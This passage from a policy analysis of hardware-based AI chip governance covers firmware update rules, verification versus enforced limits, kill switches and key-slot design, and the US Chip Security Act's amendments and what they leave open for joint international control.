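Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can become more permissive but never stricter. The simplest way to create one is to stop forcing updates. Owners would then install only updates that benefited them, such as by permitting a new kind of work. They could refuse any update that would make their chips report to a government, though they might still unknowingly install a hidden restriction.

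The disadvantage for a treaty is that nobody can force owners to install security repairs. A cheating owner would keep firmware that failed to block something it should have blocked. Governments also could not add a restriction after learning of a new risk, or introduce operating licenses if the first version lacked them.

A ratchet therefore suits chips whose first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI accident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves them unsure of its extent. Governments might pause advanced AI research and introduce new chips that prohibited all large computations. Updates would then permit kinds of work as researchers showed them to be safe. The first chips would go to data centers that only ran approved models, and research would gradually move to the new chips. The plan could still fail if better algorithms made computations below the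 original size limit dangerous.

### Is it more stable only to verify?

If the chips only report what they have done, owners can update voluntarily and no approver can use expiry to switch them off. A state can still break the agreement whenever it likes, but Aarne and Petrie argue that verification alone may be more stable, because the other states can respond as soon as they detect the violation.

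Under enforced rules, a state that found a way around the restrictions could use it while its rivals' chips were still restricted. If that state also had a veto over updates, it could block any update that would lift the restrictions on its rivals. They would then have to find their own way around the restrictions, which might take a long time. The possibility of falling so far behind could alone make enforced rules unacceptable to major powers.

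Aarne and Petrie illustrate the argument with a model of two rival states. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1 to each. If one breaks it, both race to develop AI, and there is a probability c that the race ends in catastrophe. If it doesn't, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability p, and winning has a value of W. Losing and catastrophe both have a value of 0. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement as long as

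W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

With their example values of W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, p must be below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. Suppose quick detection under a verification agreement limits the first state's chance of winning to 60%. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, less than the 1 the state would give up. If a secret way around enforced rules raises the chance to 85%, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.15, so a rational state would break it.

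The 60% and 85% are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of these quantities. The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If W is 2 instead of 1.5, even a 60% chance makes cheating worthwhile, because 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.08, which is greater than 1. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing had a value of 0.3, the threshold would fall from 74% to about 68%.

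Enforced rules also have the advantage that no single state can suddenly abandon them. The end of a verification agreement, by contrast, would release large amounts of unrestricted computing power at once and could start a very dangerous race. Enforced rules would also be safer if a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive lead, because a response after detection would come too late. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such a rapid lead particularly plausible.

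Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise in which owners commit their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early. States could exchange such commitments without creating a common authority to write the rules. If each commitment lasted 180 days and the states had agreed to renew after 90, a state that failed to renew would give the others 90 days' warning.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements, six of which include a way to disable chips, through kill switches, firmware licensing or both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists remote deactivation as one possible tool, which an executive council could use to disable chips whose compliance it couldn't verify.

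The draft also provides for a shutdown that doesn't depend on firmware. If inspectors cannot determine what the chips are doing, the operators must power them off, and inspectors or other approved methods then confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole data center from a single point. The shutdown requires no approver's signature, but the host state has to let the inspectors in. It could also expel them and turn the power back on, though the other states would know immediately.

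## Which choices must be made before the first chips are sold?

Governments can renegotiate a chip's rules for as long as the chip is in use, but only if it has the hardware to carry out the new rules, and nobody can add that hardware after the sale. The first state to require governance functions therefore decides, perhaps unintentionally, whether other states can ever share control of the same chips.

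### What an update can reverse

| Choice | Can an update change it? | Why it matters for joint control |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage code | No | It determines which signatures the chip checks at start-up |
| Key slots | No, but signers can fill empty ones | Without a spare slot, the first signer cannot hand over control |
| Fuse space | No, and each use leaves less | A full counter can no longer block a flawed release |
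| Checking several signatures | Only above the permanent code | Someone with access to the board can get around a check added later |
| Secure memory and clock | No | Licenses and expiry dates depend on them |
| Rules | Yes | States can agree on them later |
| Thresholds, such as the number of approvals | Yes, if the chip reads them from signed data | States can join or leave |
| Reporting | Yes, within what the chip can measure | States can ask for more evidence, or less |

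A key slot is a group of fuses that stores a public key or its hash. The simplest way to prepare for seven approvers would be to reserve seven slots. Seven 384-bit hashes would use 7 × 384 = 2,688 fuses, and replacing a lost key would require another slot.

Storing one hash of the whole signer list, including the number of signatures required, would save fuses. Each firmware package would contain the list, and the permanent code would hash it and compare the result with the hash in the fuses. A slot would then need 384 fuses whether the list named one government or 20. Eight slots, or 3,072 fuses, would allow seven changes of list. On the first chips, the list could name the United States alone. To add other countries, the United States would sign a new list, and the permanent code would burn its hash into the next slot and retire the old one. This design is an extrapolation from Caliptra,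 which can already identify a chip's owner by a hash in its fuses.

Version counters need a similar allowance. If a chip will be in use for five years and its signers raise the minimum firmware version every three months, the counter needs 20 steps, or 60 fuses in Caliptra's recommended layout of three fuses per step. Separate counters for firmware and policy would need 120 fuses in total.

Designers have good reason to keep permanent code short, because nobody can repair a bug in it. It suits small, stable tasks like counting signatures and checking a log proof, but not a training limit, which governments will probably want to change. The permanent code should also support more than one type of signature. If it supported only RSA, a quantum computer that could forge RSA signatures would defeat the check on every chip already sold.

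Leaving these parts out could delay joint control for years. Suppose the United States requires a location check in 2027, then agrees with China in 2029 that both must sign later updates. If the permanent code can check only one signature, chip makers must redesign their chips and wait for the old ones to become obsolete. By Petrie and Aarne's estimates, that takes 3.7 to 7.9 years, so the old chips would remain useful for advanced AI until between late 2032 and late 2036. If the first chips could already check two signatures, switching to joint control would take only as long as installing an update on every chip.

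### Building the control into the circuits

A state could instead put one control permanently into the chip, as in Petrie's embedded off-switch, which spreads about 10,000 license-checking blocks across the circuits. The blocks should resist physical attacks much better than firmware does, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them instead of a single check. At an illustrative hour per block, defeating all 10,000 would take about 417 days of continuous work on a single chip. But because the blocks are copies of one another, a mistake in how they check signatures might let an attacker bypass all of them at once without touching the circuits.

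Such a mistake would also last as long as the chip. The Clipper Chip's 16-bit checksum was too short, and nobody could lengthen it in chips already sold. If the same mistake were in firmware, the maker could fix it with an update, and a regulator could refuse new licenses to chips that had not installed it.

Joint control is also harder to add later, because the regulator's public key is part of the circuit. Several governments could share the matching private key, but to rule out a hidden complete copy, they would have to agree on joint control and create the shares together before the factory made the chips.

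The off-switch has one advantage for a foreign owner. Its circuit can only allow or stop an operation, so an update cannot turn it into spyware. But the owner would have to accept a permanent kill switch, and NVIDIA's complaint about permanent flaws fully applies to it. The chip's ordinary firmware could also still spy.

The off-switch therefore suits a state that mainly wants to stop smuggled chips and doesn't expect to share control. A state that might share control would do better to make the signature check permanent and leave the rules in firmware. That gives up some physical protection, since an attacker would again have to defeat only one check instead of thousands.

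### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The Chip Security Act could soon make these design questions a matter of American law. It grew out of Representative Bill Foster's plan, reported by Reuters, to track exported chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting. The bill that eight lawmakers from both parties introduced on May 15, 2025, covered only tracking. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would require makers to include location-verification technology in their chips before exporting them.

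Supporters have since tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that month that the plan in the Senate was to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing objected at once. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, calls the move a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry.

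Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense package (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, relaying a Bloomberg report). As of December 4, the bill was not yet law. The final package was due for release within days, and its wording may differ from the earlier versions.

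Two of those versions show how the bill has changed. Both are amendments that Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan drafted for the House defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) set out two phases, a location check within a year and then improvements. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) kept that structure but gave the Secretary of Commerce more discretion.

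| Subject | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | A mechanism that permits location verification | A mechanism that reliably verifies whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Differences between buyers | No provision | Mechanisms may vary by region and by party |
| Later "enhancements" | The Secretary must require any that an assessment identifies | The Secretary may require those that seem appropriate |
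| Chips that need the enhancements | Any covered product | Products at the time of export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country |
| Purposes of the enhancements | Export control, plus any national security or foreign policy aim the Secretary thinks appropriate | Export control, US technology leadership and smooth implementation |

Both versions allow the mechanism to be in firmware, as well as software, hardware and physical measures, including periodic inspections and statements from American companies that they still control their chips. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that this flexibility protects offline data centers, which could choose inspections. But the Secretary decides which methods are acceptable, so an owner isn't guaranteed the option of an inspection instead of an online check.

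The June amendment also weakened the first requirement. The version a House committee passed in March, as Rehman quotes it, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The amended version required verification consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress.

### What the June amendment leaves open

Huizenga's amendment neither requires nor forbids **a kill switch**. It states that nothing in it may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, and gives a kill switch as an example. This means the Secretary doesn't have to require one, but a ban would need different wording, such as "the Secretary may not require".

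The Secretary would still need a legal power to demand a kill switch. The first requirement probably doesn't provide it, because its purpose is to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, and a kill switch doesn't do that. The enhancements give the Secretary more latitude. The assessment behind them must examine ways to prevent tampering, and may examine any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". An operating license, which is close to the second half of Foster's original plan, would fit that description. The amendment also preserves the Secretary's other powers under export-control law. A court might conclude that Congress did not intend to authorize kill switches, but a foreign buyer could not count on that.

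The amendment also doesn't direct the Secretary to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, such as new circuits. This limit doesn't cover enhancements with other purposes. The first requirement must also use techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. So the first mandated chips would probably have the permanent code and key slots that their makers had already chosen for other reasons.

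**Chips already abroad** would mostly be exempt from the enhancements. The June amendment applies them when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that stays with its owner in a data center in Singapore would not need them, but it might if the owner sold it to another company there. The August 2025 draft had no such limit and could have covered chips already in use. The June limit restricts only what the Secretary can require under this power. NVIDIA could still release the same update for older chips, and a customer might install it without knowing that a regulator had prompted it.

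The enhancements could continue for a long time. If the law took effect on December 31, 2026, the main dates would be:

1. By July 29, 2027, the Secretary reports to Congress on possible mechanisms.
2. By September 27, 2027, the Secretary publishes draft regulations.
3. By December 31, 2027, the final rule and the first requirement take effect.
4. By December 31, 2028, the Secretary completes the first assessment of enhancements, and then repeats it every year for three years.
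5. Until December 31, 2033, the Secretary may require enhancements that follow from the last assessment.

A buyer in 2028 would therefore know the first rule but not what the next five years might add.

**Control of the updates** does not appear in the amendment, which has no rule about who signs firmware, no duty to tell owners before an update changes a governance function, and no public log. The Secretary must consult the public about the regulations, and the reports to Congress must be unclassified, though they may have classified annexes. Outsiders would probably learn that Commerce required a location check, but not necessarily that a maker had signed a different firmware image for chips in one country.

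Allowing mechanisms to vary "by geographical region and by party" makes this omission more serious. The stated purpose is to match the checks to the risk of smuggling, which is sensible because a trusted cloud company may need fewer checks than an unknown reseller. But this variation also makes targeted updates an ordinary part of the system. An unexpected firmware hash would be a warning if every customer were supposed to have the same firmware, but if firmware legally varies by buyer, it may mean only that the buyer is in a different category.

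The Secretary could also keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip. This record would help investigators find diverted chips, but it would also give the government most of the information it would need to choose targets for a hostile update.

The amendment tells the Secretary to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing enhancements. Commerce could use that instruction to require a log or independent review of updates, or it could decide that ordinary security testing is enough.

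### The industry's objections and Foster's account

Chip companies have mostly argued about whether the tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A letter from technology and chip trade associations asked for years of further review and for global-scale validation.

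The CAIS Action Fund calls that last demand a Catch-22, since nobody can test a system globally before deploying it. It adds that prototypes already run on H100 chips and quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The companies have a fair point that a prototype on a few chips doesn't show how often a global system would raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million chips, investigators would have 1,000 cases to examine. But a gradual rollout could measure the error rate, so uncertainty about it is a better reason to start small than to reject deployment.

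Foster gave a different account of NVIDIA's position in an interview with MIT Technology Review on November 12, 2026, as relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster said NVIDIA representatives working on the technical questions had indicated that the company could implement the safeguards. They never put this in writing, but their reaction in the discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. The bill's toughest option would have a GPU signal its location when it comes online. Foster had not asked why NVIDIA wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

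This is a bill sponsor's recollection of private conversations, and it gives only one side. It is still plausible, because it agrees with NVIDIA's statement about software and with the compulsory location checks the company announced 18 days after the interview. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was then preparing for questions from Congress about export controls.

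If Foster is right, the industry's claim that the checks may be infeasible looks weak. NVIDIA's separate warning about backdoors would still apply, because the channel that delivers a location check can be abused even if the check works perfectly. The easier it is for NVIDIA to add a check to existing chips, the more a foreign owner has to worry about what else it could add.

### Provisions that would keep joint control possible

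Congress could pass a law against smuggling without settling who will control AI chips in the 2030s. To keep that question open, the law would need provisions that the June amendment lacks. Each would require the United States to give up some money, speed or power.

1. **Permanent code that can check several signatures and a log proof.** At first it could require only one American signature. The United States would have to wait for new chips or accept weaker checks on existing ones, and longer permanent code would have more room for bugs that nobody could repair.
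2. **Spare slots for signer lists, with no other way in.** Using a debug key or appointing a new owner would need the same approvals as an update. After a handover, the United States could not take control back in a crisis. It also could not rescue the chips if the approvers lost too many keys.
3. **A public log with witnesses outside the United States.** It would cover firmware, policies and signer lists. The government could no longer send a secret update to catch smugglers, and smugglers could study each repair.
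4. **One firmware image for all buyers.** Differences between regions would be in published settings. Commerce could still treat a buyer in one country more strictly than a buyer in another, but it would have to do so openly and might have to defend the difference to an ally.
5. **Notice to owners.** An update could not raise the minimum firmware version until, for example, 30 days after publication. A known flaw might stay open for those 30 days. An exception for urgent repairs would shorten the delay, but a hostile update could use the same exception unless outside reviewers had to confirm the emergency.
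6. **A real ban on hidden or disabling functions.** The Secretary could not order firmware that stops a chip or collects data beyond what the law lists. The United States would lose a way to switch off smuggled chips and would have to find them instead.
7. **A separate keeper for the chip register.** The people who sign updates would not know which chip belongs to whom. Investigations of smuggling would take longer, because officials would need permission to match a chip to its user.
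8. **The same functions in American data centers.** The June amendment does not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. Extending them would impose costs on American companies and expose information about American computing to foreign inspectors.
9. **A published procedure for admitting other states.** It would specify who can propose a new signer list and what evidence an applicant must provide. The United States would have less freedom to bargain case by case, and Congress would have to let an agency accept decisions that Washington could not overrule alone.

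The eighth provision matters more for a treaty with China than it may appear to. Faisal reports that another bill in the defense package would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If such a block lasts, China will own few of the most advanced American chips, and its main interest in them will be knowing how American companies use theirs. A system that tracks only exported chips would not provide this information. To get it, China would presumably have to open its own data centers and domestic chips to similar checks.

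A law that made chips easier to trust could also help American exporters. Under both of Huizenga's versions, the Secretary would consider looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms, and the 2025 draft included language about larger shipments to partner countries. Buyers in those countries would have more reason to accept the mechanisms if they could see every update. This benefit is uncertain because some buyers may care more about price and supply than about who signs the firmware.

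Of the nine provisions, the first two need to be in the chip's design. Congress could add most of the others later, but the public log should start before the maker signs the first governance firmware. Suppose the maker signs an unlogged image in 2027 and the log starts in 2030. A chip's permanent code would still accept the old image, which outsiders may never have seen, unless the chip had raised its minimum version past that image or begun to require a log proof.

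The bill's timetable makes the design provisions difficult, because the first requirement would take effect within a year, while Petrie and Aarne expect new governance circuits to take one to four years to reach all the leading designs. Congress could deal with this by requiring only inspections and a location check for existing chips. The check would run in server software that the owner can read and remove. Governance functions that the owner cannot remove would be limited to chips with the permanent parts. Smugglers could hide existing chips more easily by deleting the software, and the United States would have to accept that weakness for several years in exchange for a system that its rivals might eventually join.
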